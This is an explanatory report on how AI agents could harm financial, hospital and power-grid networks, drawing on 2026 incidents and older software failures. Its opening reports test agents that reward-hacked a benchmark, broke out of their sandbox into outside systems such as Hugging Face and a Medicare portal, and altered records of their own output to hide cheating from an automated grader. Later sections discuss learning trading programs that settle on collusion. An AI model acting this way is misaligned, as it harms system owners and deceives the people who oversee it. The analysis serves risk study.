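In the cases Transluce examined, the agents were often trying to answer ordinary research questions and turned to other methods when the usual ones failed. News reports often call these agents "rogue". Outlook India objects that the word may suggest a model that has become conscious or decided on its own to attack governments.

In its account of the Hugging Face case, OpenAI also points to how it had trained and tested its models. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also unintentionally rewarded models for cheating during training. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software gained access to the original, copied it and was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely later. On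 this account, the agents were pursuing the score they had been trained to pursue, and the sandbox failed to contain them.

OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on what the agents were looking for from Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that the agents sought solutions to the test, while METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Neither explanation involves hostility towards Hugging Face.

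Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, called OpenAI's testing "totally normal" in an interview with Scientific American. He thinks the models have become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems. Laboratory work also supports the idea that agents can do harm without anyone intending it. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman et al., 2026) describes "accidental meltdowns", in which agents behave unsafely after ordinary errors, such as a missing file or an inaccessible web page, with no attacker involved.

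In its investigation, OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their own output, apparently to get a better score by hiding their cheating from the automatic grader. They described the deception openly in their written reasoning. OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers, and none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its monitors read.

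"Rogue" is a poor word if it implies a wish to do harm, since the evidence points to assigned goals, bad incentives and weak containment. But the practical consequences were the same as those of a hostile attack. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. Services Australia, which received no notice for 83 days, had to take its portal offline even though the agent was only researching medical spending.

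Motive matters more for predicting what happens next. If these agents had malicious aims of their own, a developer might hope to find the faulty model and withdraw it. But the evidence suggests that the cause is a hard task combined with broad access and a reward for finishing. Many useful agents could meet those conditions, which makes this explanation more worrying than malice for anyone putting agents into a hospital or a power company.

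### How far the evidence goes

Most of these agents ran in training or tests without the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This result is preliminary and comes from the company whose models caused the incident, but it is a good reason not to apply the test results directly to commercial products. The Medicare agent also lacked the usual safeguards, although its task had nothing to do with hacking.

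The list of cases is certainly incomplete. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*, and the total is not a count of break-ins because it includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data and says it expects this to take months. The table probably leaves out some of the longest delays, because an undiscovered intrusion has no detection date.

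None of the documented cases shows an agent inside a hospital's clinical network, a bank's ledger, a grid control centre or a military command system. The Medicare portal published statistics and did not handle patients' care. The SEC and Department of War systems that agents visited were public websites.

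## What could an AI system do in a financial network?

An AI system in a financial network could make wrong trades or payments faster than staff can stop them. It could also make a shock worse by reacting to news in the same way as many other firms' systems. Trading programs that learn from experience could settle on behaviour that keeps their profits high at other investors' expense. An agent with a valid account could change a record or a payment without being noticed. None of the documented incidents of 2026 happened inside a bank's ledger, so the evidence comes from older failures of conventional software, simulated markets, and what firms tell their regulators.

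### How much authority financial firms give to AI

In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms behave, published their fourth survey of AI use. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 86% of the 196 respondents used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, although the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions had changed.

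Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that, of the smaller group of 105 firms that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Agents could take actions within set restrictions at 46% of the firms, had "conditional autonomy" at 22%, and had broad autonomy at 2%, or about two firms. These results cover only the firms that took part, so they show that some firms let agents act but not how common this is across the sector.

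The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, concluded in November 2026 that the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited. In June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, had said in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

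Official concern has grown within about a year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, told MPs that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By November 2026 he was warning that AI trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Liquidity is the ease with which people can buy or sell something without moving its price much.

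Many firms also rely on the same suppliers. The 2024 survey found that a third of AI uses came from outside companies, up from 17% in 2022, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. The three most-used suppliers in each category made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of model providers and 33% of data providers. Competing banks may therefore be running the same model on the same company's computers.

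Regulators know little about what these systems do from day to day. A survey every two years can show that a firm has agents with conditional autonomy, but not what orders they sent on a given afternoon or how many rivals' agents sent the same ones. The FCA has said it will extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses, which should help. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has issued 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, on matters such as testing and incident management. These practices may improve firms' own controls, but a regulator would still need data from many firms at once to see whether their agents were acting together.

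### One system that acts wrongly at machine speed

On 1 August 2012, a software error at Knight Capital, a US broker, led to a loss of more than $460 million. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was originally designed to stop when a counter showed that the customer's order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

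In late July 2012, Knight installed new code so its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When orders for the new programme arrived on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the setting started Power Peg. Because it had no working counter, Power Peg kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. From 212 customer orders, the router made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks in roughly 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Its eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes.

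Knight's trades also affected other investors, some of whom got worse prices than they would have otherwise and some better. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m., well before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

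After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's $2 million limit and could not stop orders. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these had come from. In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

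Power Peg was a conventional program, but an AI agent with the same access could cause the same kind of loss, because an exchange receives a correctly formed order whether a person, a script or an agent produced it. Staff could also fail to notice that the agent was responsible. Knight's staff saw the positions but did not know which part of their own system was creating them.

An AI agent's error would probably be harder to diagnose than Power Peg's. Power Peg repeated one rule that an engineer could find in the code, but running an agent again may not reproduce its error. However, an order router can usually send thousands of orders in less time than a language model needs to choose an action. The greater danger may be an agent that can start or reconfigure fast trading software, since one bad decision could then set off millions of trades.

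Even without trading, AI could make Knight's mistake more common, because firms that update their software more often have more chances to miss a server. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Bank of England said more capable AI would probably require financial firms to update their software more often, and that the updates themselves could disrupt operations.

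### Many systems that react alike

A market can also fail when many programs each do something reasonable at the same time. The best-known example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered.

Chilton (2010) recalled in *Crash Cart* that traders were already nervous about economic news from Europe and that sellers were having trouble finding buyers. Bart Chilton was then a commissioner at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. One firm set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth more than $4 billion. E-minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

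The firm used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would aim to sell 900 in the next. High volume usually means plenty of buyers when the market is calm, but in a panic volume can rise because people are rushing to sell. A program with this rule then sells faster when buyers are scarce.

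Other traders pulled back from the market, which reduced liquidity further. Traders who profit from price differences between related markets moved to other venues, and the disruption spread within minutes. Some securities traded at absurd prices, according to Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*. Withdrawing from a market that is behaving strangely is a sensible precaution for one firm, but when many firms do it at once, no buyers are left.

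Everyone could see the fall as it happened, but explaining it took months. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists preliminary findings on 18 May and final ones on 30 September, almost five months after the crash. Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit".

These were conventional programs too, written by different firms. AI could make such reactions more alike if firms use the same models or train their own on the same data. Economists have shown that a well-designed market can produce sensible prices even when individual traders are naive, but *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that this argument assumes the traders' mistakes are independent.

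Some simple statistics show why this matters. Suppose that each of *N* traders misjudges the value of a share by a random error with standard deviation σ (its typical size), and that any two traders' errors have correlation ρ. The typical size of their average error is then:

σ × √(1/*N* + ρ(1 − 1/*N*))

If 100 traders are each typically wrong by $1 and their errors are independent, the errors mostly cancel out and the average estimate is off by about 10 cents. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average is off by about 71 cents. Adding more traders barely helps, because the shared part of the error never cancels.

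Nobody knows what the correlation would be for real trading agents. Two firms could use the same model but give it different instructions, data and limits, and their agents might then behave quite differently. The Bank of England is studying this in Project Logos, an experiment with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank. The project has language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market to find out which design features lead to herding, where they all buy or sell together. Business Quarter described the work as continuing in November 2026 and gave no results.

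Herding could also affect bank deposits. Suppose thousands of people tell their agents to keep their savings in a safe account with a good interest rate. A worrying report about one bank appears, and the agents move the money out within minutes. Each agent has done what its owner asked, but the bank may not have enough cash to cover the withdrawals, because banks lend out much of what they take in. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that legitimate agents acting for ordinary customers could speed up bank runs in this way, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

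### Learning systems that settle on collusion

Trading programs that learn by trial and error may collude against everyone else without being told to. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested this in a simulated market.

In each round, a few trading programs receive information about the true value of a new asset and choose how much to buy or sell. They trade alongside "noise traders", whose orders are unrelated to that value, and investors who respond to the price but not to news. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders. When the programs trade heavily on their information, the price moves closer to the true value and each trade earns less. The programs would earn the most as a group if they all traded lightly, but any one of them could earn more in a single round by trading heavily while the others held back.

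The programs use a method called Q-learning. Each keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from every action in every situation. The situation consists of the last round's price and true value, and the current true value. After each round, the program updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how much weight the latest result gets, and δ sets how much future profit counts. At first the programs choose many actions at random, then they increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. They cannot communicate and have no information about who else is trading.

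Dou and his colleagues found that the programs made more than competitive profits across a wide range of conditions, in two different ways.

When there was little noise, the price revealed how heavily the programs had traded. If it had moved only moderately in response to the news, they kept trading lightly. If it had moved sharply, which suggested that one of them had traded heavily, they all traded heavily for a while. This made it costly for any program to trade heavily while the others traded lightly. Economists had already described this pattern, called a price-trigger strategy, among human firms that cooperate without an explicit agreement.

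When there was a lot of noise, the price carried too little information for this to work, but the programs often still held back because of a flaw in how they learned. When a heavy trade lost money through bad luck, the program would lower its estimate of that strategy and stop trying it, so it never collected the results that would have corrected the estimate. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the first pattern.

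Other simulations had similar results. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) summarises work by Cont and Xiong (2024), who found that learning market makers settled on a wider gap between their buying and selling prices than competition would produce. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) simulated two firms that sold products and used a more modern learning method. The firms could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds. In 36% of the simulations, the threat of retaliation made it unprofitable for either firm to undercut the other for one round.

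Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so programs with no agreement, communication or intent cannot be colluding. He has a reasonable point about the word, but other investors lose the same money whatever the behaviour is called. Dou and colleagues also note that antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent. Investigators could therefore miss behaviour that involves neither.

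The effect may be fragile. According to *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, some earlier Q-learning results disappeared when researchers added noise, and programs that explore more might collude less. Dou and colleagues partly answer this objection, since their second pattern appears in noisy markets. However, that pattern depends on programs giving up on good strategies too early, and a better learning method might avoid that mistake.

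The most serious problem is that these markets are much simpler than real ones. The same few programs play the same game repeatedly, whereas real traders face new competitors, changing rules and many assets at once. Learning is also slow. If each of Frick's 50,000 rounds were a trading day, learning would take about 200 years. At one round a second, it would take about 14 hours, which is more plausible for high-speed traders, but only if conditions stay stable enough for what the programs learn to remain useful. These studies give good reason to look for algorithmic collusion in real markets, but they do not show that it is happening there. We can also learn little from them about language-model agents, which work very differently from a table of estimates.

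Barr also warned that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets, though he did not report a case. If a program is rewarded only for profit, nothing discourages it from using profitable but illegal tactics unless its designers build in a restriction.

### Altered records and payments under a valid account

An agent can cause a financial loss without trading. For example, a company might use an agent to keep its suppliers' details up to date. If the agent reads a false message about a supplier's new bank account, it might change the account number. A week later, the company's payment system would send the usual amount to the new account.

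Every automatic check may pass, because the agent was entitled to edit the record, the invoice was real, and the company had enough money. The accounts balance because the payment has a matching entry, which is what bookkeeping checks for. The log shows a routine update from a trusted account. The supplier may be the first to notice, when the payment doesn't arrive.

An AI system could also make records false without any attacker, through an honest error or specification gaming. For example, an agent told to clear a bank's list of unmatched transactions might pair entries that do not belong together.

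Barr warned that a bank might not be able to confirm whether an AI agent trying to act on a customer's account has the customer's permission. So far, according to Breeden, consumers have mostly used agents for recommendations and made the payments themselves, but companies are working to automate payments too. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee said that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented, and what authority it had. It also found that nobody has settled who is liable when such a transaction goes wrong. Some institutions have responded by restricting outside agents' access to customers' accounts.

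### What limits, circuit breakers and reversals can stop

Financial networks have more built-in protection against runaway software than most others. Pre-trade limits block orders that are too large or look wrong. Circuit breakers pause trading when prices move too far. Institutions can sometimes cancel a trade or return a payment. These protections arguably limit the damage an AI system could do.

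Pre-trade limits should work very well against an error like Knight's. A simple comparison of orders entering and leaving the router would have exposed the problem, and it would expose a similar error by an AI agent. Knight's final positions were worth about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the $2 million limit on the account where they accumulated. If that limit had been able to block orders, the loss would have been far smaller.

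But US rules already required brokers to have such controls. Knight's compliance department had reviewed its systems and decided they met the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had a control on order prices, but it did not apply to the 212 orders that started the trouble. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks mistakenly quoted prices based on test data. It fixed that system but did not look broadly at the others. A limit protects a firm only if it covers the system that fails, and a firm that does not know what an agent can do may not have put a limit in the right place.

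Limits at individual firms are less useful against herding. A hundred firms can each stay within their own limits while their combined selling overwhelms the market. Circuit breakers suit this problem better because they respond to the market as a whole, and a pause gives people time to find out what is happening. Breeden has asked whether AI trading needs similar market-wide safeguards that could limit or stop trading. But a pause in share trading would not stop agents from withdrawing deposits.

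None of these protections is likely to catch the kind of collusion that Dou and colleagues describe. The programs profit by trading *less* than competitors would, so their orders are small and prices move moderately, with no crash to trigger a circuit breaker and no single mistaken trade to cancel. To detect the harm, a regulator would have to estimate what prices would have been if the programs had competed, which is much harder than checking whether an order is too big.

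Unnoticed changes to records can also get past limits, since the payments that follow may be normal in size. Those payments can be reversed only after someone finds the error, and by then the recipient may have spent or moved the money. Breeden has suggested that key firms may need to be able to rebuild their core systems quickly after an attack. That would help a bank whose systems have stopped working, but if an agent altered a record before the bank made its backup, the bank would restore the false record too.

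## What could an AI system do in a hospital network?

An AI system could harm patients by stopping a hospital's computers, giving staff false information, or making predictions that slowly get worse. Staff notice quickly when the computers stop, and researchers have measured the effect on patients. A wrong dose that looks normal, or a risk score that has become less accurate, is much easier to miss, so there is less evidence about how many people such errors harm.

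### When the computers stop

Doctors need records to check for allergies, laboratory results to choose treatments, and schedules to coordinate patients, staff and operating theatres. The best evidence on losing these services comes from ransomware attacks, in which malicious software locks an organisation's systems until it pays a ransom. People carried out these attacks, and AI was not the reported cause of any outage described here.

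On 12 May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware locked 34 English hospital trusts out of their records and devices such as MRI scanners. Another 46 trusts were disrupted because they shared systems with infected organisations or took precautions. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that admissions at infected trusts fell by about 6% during the following week. Those trusts cancelled about 13,500 outpatient appointments, and the lost activity was worth £5.9 million. Across the health service, at least 139 cancelled appointments were for patients with possible cancer.

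Deaths in emergency departments did not rise, but the researchers call this a crude measure of harm. They could not count complications or find out how long patients waited for new appointments. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found higher mortality scores in 2017 at trusts that WannaCry affected. This is only an association, and the affected trusts may already have differed from the others.

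The loss of a single service can last for months. On 3 June 2024, criminals used ransomware to attack Synnovis, a company that tests blood and other samples for London hospitals. According to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025), the attack delayed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures, and Synnovis did not fully restore its services until December. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reports that one patient died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that King's College Hospital's trust named "a long wait for a blood test result" among several contributing factors.

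In February 2024, ransomware hit Change Healthcare, a US company that handles insurance checks, pharmacy transactions and medical claims. In the American Hospital Association's *AHA Survey* (2024), 74% of nearly 1,000 hospitals said the attack affected direct patient care. The association represents hospitals, which were losing money at the time, and the survey did not measure patients' health.

The strongest evidence on deaths comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), a study of US Medicare patients that matched ransomware attacks to hospitals' insurance claims. According to its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), patient volume fell by 17–24% in the first week, and in-hospital mortality rose by 34–38% among patients already in hospital when an attack began.

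In an earlier version of the paper, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied 74 attacks on 163 hospitals. They estimated roughly 8 to 12 extra deaths per 1,000 patients already admitted, depending on which hospitals served as the comparison. The lower estimate was only marginally significant, and deaths within 30 days of discharge did not rise similarly. Neighbouring hospitals took in most of the displaced patients without a detectable increase in mortality.

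Stopping an intruder can itself interrupt care. On 26 October 2026, the University of New Mexico's health system detected a break-in at about 11:30 a.m. and asked staff to unplug their computers about 40 minutes later. It diverted ambulances and cancelled that day's clinic appointments, according to Help Net Security's *Cyberattack disrupts University of New Mexico hospitals, extortion group claims attack* (2026). The system runs the state's only Level 1 trauma centre, so New Mexico briefly had no emergency department equipped for the most serious injuries, according to NDTV's *US Hospital Network Closes Clinics, Diverts Ambulances After Cyberattack*. All the system's hospitals reopened the same day.

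An AI agent could cause a similar outage without malware. If it had administrator privileges, it might delete a database to clear an error, or disable accounts that it wrongly identified as unused. Ransomware criminals make themselves known to demand money, but no ransom demand would alert staff to an agent's mistake, and they might spend hours looking for a fault in the laboratory software while the agent continued to make changes. If they suspected the agent but did not know which systems it could reach, they might have to unplug everything, as the staff in New Mexico did.

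In *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) collected 316 reported harms, 132 from published studies and 184 from Reddit posts. They identified two groups at particular risk. One is patients with emergencies such as strokes and cardiac arrests, for whom minutes matter. The other is patients who depend on digital equipment or prescriptions and can deteriorate quickly, including people with cancer or diabetes. The Reddit posts make the collection a useful list of what can go wrong, but it cannot show how often these harms occur.

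### Wrong information that looks right

A hospital's computers can also keep running while showing false information. An AI system that drafts patient summaries might leave out an allergy. One that prepares prescriptions might choose a dose that is within the normal adult range but too high for a patient with failing kidneys. Software that sorts X-rays might put an urgent scan at the bottom of the queue, and a triage tool might give a seriously ill patient a low score. Each of these outputs is in the expected format, so it would pass a check for missing or impossible values.

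An agent that can edit records could also introduce errors that are hard to notice. For example, an agent asked to remove duplicate entries from medication lists might delete one of two similar drug names although the patient takes both drugs. The shortened list then goes to the pharmacy and the patient's family doctor and appears in the discharge letter. A nurse who compares these copies will find no discrepancy. There is little public evidence on how often agents make such errors in live health records, but Ghafur and colleagues note that earlier IT failures led to drug-dosing errors and, in the worst cases, to deaths from incorrect data.

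Doctors, nurses and pharmacists check one another's work and would catch many of these errors, but they are worse at it when they have come to trust the computer. This tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence is called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80% and 20%.

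The radiologists were in an experiment and did not have the colleagues and further tests that a clinic would provide. Still, the result is a reason not to count a doctor's signature as an independent check if the doctor saw the AI's answer first.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have already relied on a predictive model that performed much worse than its supplier reported. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives.

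*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

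The researchers also measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Fierce Healthcare reports that the model achieved 0.63 in Michigan, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents.

Part of the gap comes from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The first model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so a model can appear to predict sepsis when it is partly detecting the doctor's suspicion.

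Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version's area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it performed better than the old one at every site. But when the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13–26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

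The score needed to catch that 60% also varied, from 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more cases, and nothing on the screen would have looked wrong. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

### When a model slowly gets worse

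A model can become less accurate without anyone changing it. It learned the relationship between past patients' data and their outcomes, and that relationship may change when a new disease arrives, a laboratory replaces its equipment, or doctors adopt a different treatment. Researchers call this change dataset shift. For example, a model that uses antibiotic orders may give different scores if doctors start ordering antibiotics earlier, even if their patients are no sicker.

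The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests dataset shift as one explanation, but notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched. The nurses noticed the problem because the alerts interrupted their work. If a model had drifted toward raising too few alerts, it would have interrupted them less, and the problem would have been harder to notice.

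### How many patients it takes to detect a small rise

Suppose 2.0% of a hospital's surgical patients have a serious complication, and a new AI system raises this to 2.3%. That is three more complications per 1,000 patients, too few for any surgeon to notice. A standard statistical test would need about 17,800 patients to detect it:

*n* = (1.96 × √(0.020 × 0.980) + 0.84 × √(0.023 × 0.977))² ÷ 0.003² ≈ 17,800

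The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The calculation works like this:

1. At the old rate, the hospital would expect 356 complications among 17,800 patients. Chance alone typically moves that total up or down by about 19 (the standard deviation).
2. The test treats a total as evidence of a rise only if it is at least 1.96 standard deviations above 356, which means about 393 complications. With a matching limit for unusually low totals, chance alone would cause a false alarm 5% of the time.
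3. At the new rate, the expected total is about 409, with a standard deviation of 20. The limit of 393 is 0.84 standard deviations below 409, so the total reaches it about 80% of the time.
4. By then, the higher rate has caused about 53 extra complications (17,800 × 0.003).

A hospital that performs 10,000 operations a year would need about 21 months of data, and would still have a one-in-five chance of missing the rise. This assumes that it knows its old rate exactly. If it had to estimate that rate from a comparison group, it would need about 36,700 patients in each group.

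Sequential monitoring, which updates the evidence after every patient, usually gives an answer sooner. The hospital can't just repeat the standard test every month, because each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. It could instead use the sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running score. Each complication adds 0.140 to the score, and each operation without one subtracts 0.0031. These amounts reflect how much better or worse a complication rate of 2.3% explains the result than a rate of 2.0%. The hospital concludes that the rate has risen if the score reaches 3.47, and that it hasn't if the score falls to −1.58.

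These limits give the same 80% power and 2.5% chance of wrongly signalling a rise. If the true rate is 2.3%, the test ends after about 11,200 patients on average, with about 34 extra complications instead of 53. By chance, it could take longer than the standard test.

Large rises are much easier to detect. If the rate doubled to 4%, the standard test would need about 480 patients, and there would have been about 10 extra complications by then. A small rise can therefore harm more people than a large one before anyone detects it. Ten similar hospitals that pooled their data could find the smaller rise in about two months, but the total number of extra complications before detection would be the same.

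All of this depends on someone counting the right complication from the right date. If a supplier added the AI system in an update that nobody recorded, the hospital would not know when to start the comparison. Even after detecting a rise in complications, it would have to rule out other causes, such as sicker patients or a new surgical team.

### What regulators require after release

Regulators mostly rely on manufacturers and hospitals to report harm. In the US, a manufacturer that learns its medical device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury has 30 days to report it. Hospitals must report such deaths within 10 working days. The Food and Drug Administration can also order further studies of some devices after they go on sale.

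The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device for as long as it is in use. They generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died. They must also report statistically significant increases in less serious incidents or expected side effects. Great Britain introduced similar duties in June 2025.

The EU's requirement to report trends is better suited to slow degradation than a rule about individual incidents is. But in the surgical example, dozens of patients could be harmed before the manufacturer had a statistically significant trend to report. A deadline that starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of an incident also never starts if nobody connects the complication with the software.

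Many AI systems in hospitals are not legally medical devices. US law excludes scheduling, billing and other administrative software. It also excludes some software that advises clinicians, provided that they can review the basis for its recommendations and it does not analyse medical images or signals. In the EU and Britain, the definition depends on whether the manufacturer intends the product for a medical purpose, which generally leaves out scheduling tools and general-purpose chatbots. An agent that wrongly cancels a patient's urgent cancer appointment could therefore fall outside these reporting rules, even though the delay might matter more than a mistaken sepsis alert.

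### Paper records and human checks

Hospitals already plan for computer failures and human mistakes, which limits how much harm an AI system could do. *When all computers shut down* describes a general hospital that recorded its work by hand during a ransomware attack and later entered it all into its computers. DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a small hospital in Falls City, Nebraska, switched to paper after a cyberattack, keeping its emergency room open but sending critical patients elsewhere. A hospital can stay open on paper for a time, but paper cannot replace a scanner or quickly process thousands of blood tests.

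Clinicians also protect patients against bad predictions. In Michigan, the first Epic model was less sensitive than doctors' ordinary practice, so doctors probably recognised many of the sepsis cases it missed. That protection may weaken as the models improve. The second version's correct warnings typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, depending on the health system. Staff who get used to such early warnings could start to treat the absence of a warning as reassurance.

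Paper records help only once staff switch to them. Staff do that when the computers fail, but they have no reason to when the computers are working and nobody has noticed that a medication list is false.

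## What could an AI system do in a power grid?

One more failed line can black out a power grid within minutes, whereas a hospital can work on paper for days. An AI system could contribute to a blackout by giving operators bad advice, changing settings, falsifying readings, or switching many devices on or off together. No public evidence shows that one has done so. However, failed alarm software contributed to the largest blackout in North American history, and human attackers have used computer networks to cut off electricity in Ukraine.

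### Why supply and demand must match

Power lines store almost no energy, so power stations have to generate electricity at the moment people use it. The frequency of the alternating current shows whether supply matches demand. It is normally 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America, and the large generators in conventional power stations spin in step with it. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy is drawn from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls.

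This formula gives the initial rate of the fall:

df/dt = f0 × ΔP / (2 × E)

Here f0 is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing power, and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines. The 2 is there because the stored energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so a machine that loses 1% of its speed loses about 2% of its energy.

Suppose a 50 Hz grid has machines that store 150 gigawatt-seconds (GW·s), and it suddenly loses a power station that was producing 1.5 GW:

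50 × 1.5 / (2 × 150) = 0.25 Hz per second

If nothing responds, the grid's frequency falls to 49 Hz in four seconds, and the machines release 6 GW·s, or 4% of their stored energy. Automatic equipment set to act at 49 Hz would then start disconnecting customers, which engineers call load shedding. In practice, other generators and batteries automatically increase their output and usually stop the fall sooner.

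Solar panels and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through electronics, so they add little of this stored energy unless engineers program them to imitate it. If they replaced enough conventional power stations to halve E, the same loss would lower the grid's frequency to 49 Hz in about two seconds.

Nobody can diagnose a fault in four seconds, and a language model probably can't either, so automatic equipment handles the first response. Staff do most of their work beforehand, keeping spare generation ready and trying to run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single large line or power station. An AI system could therefore do serious harm by using up this safety margin. The grid would run normally until the next fault, perhaps days later, and investigators might at first blame the fault alone.

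### Advice, settings, readings and demand

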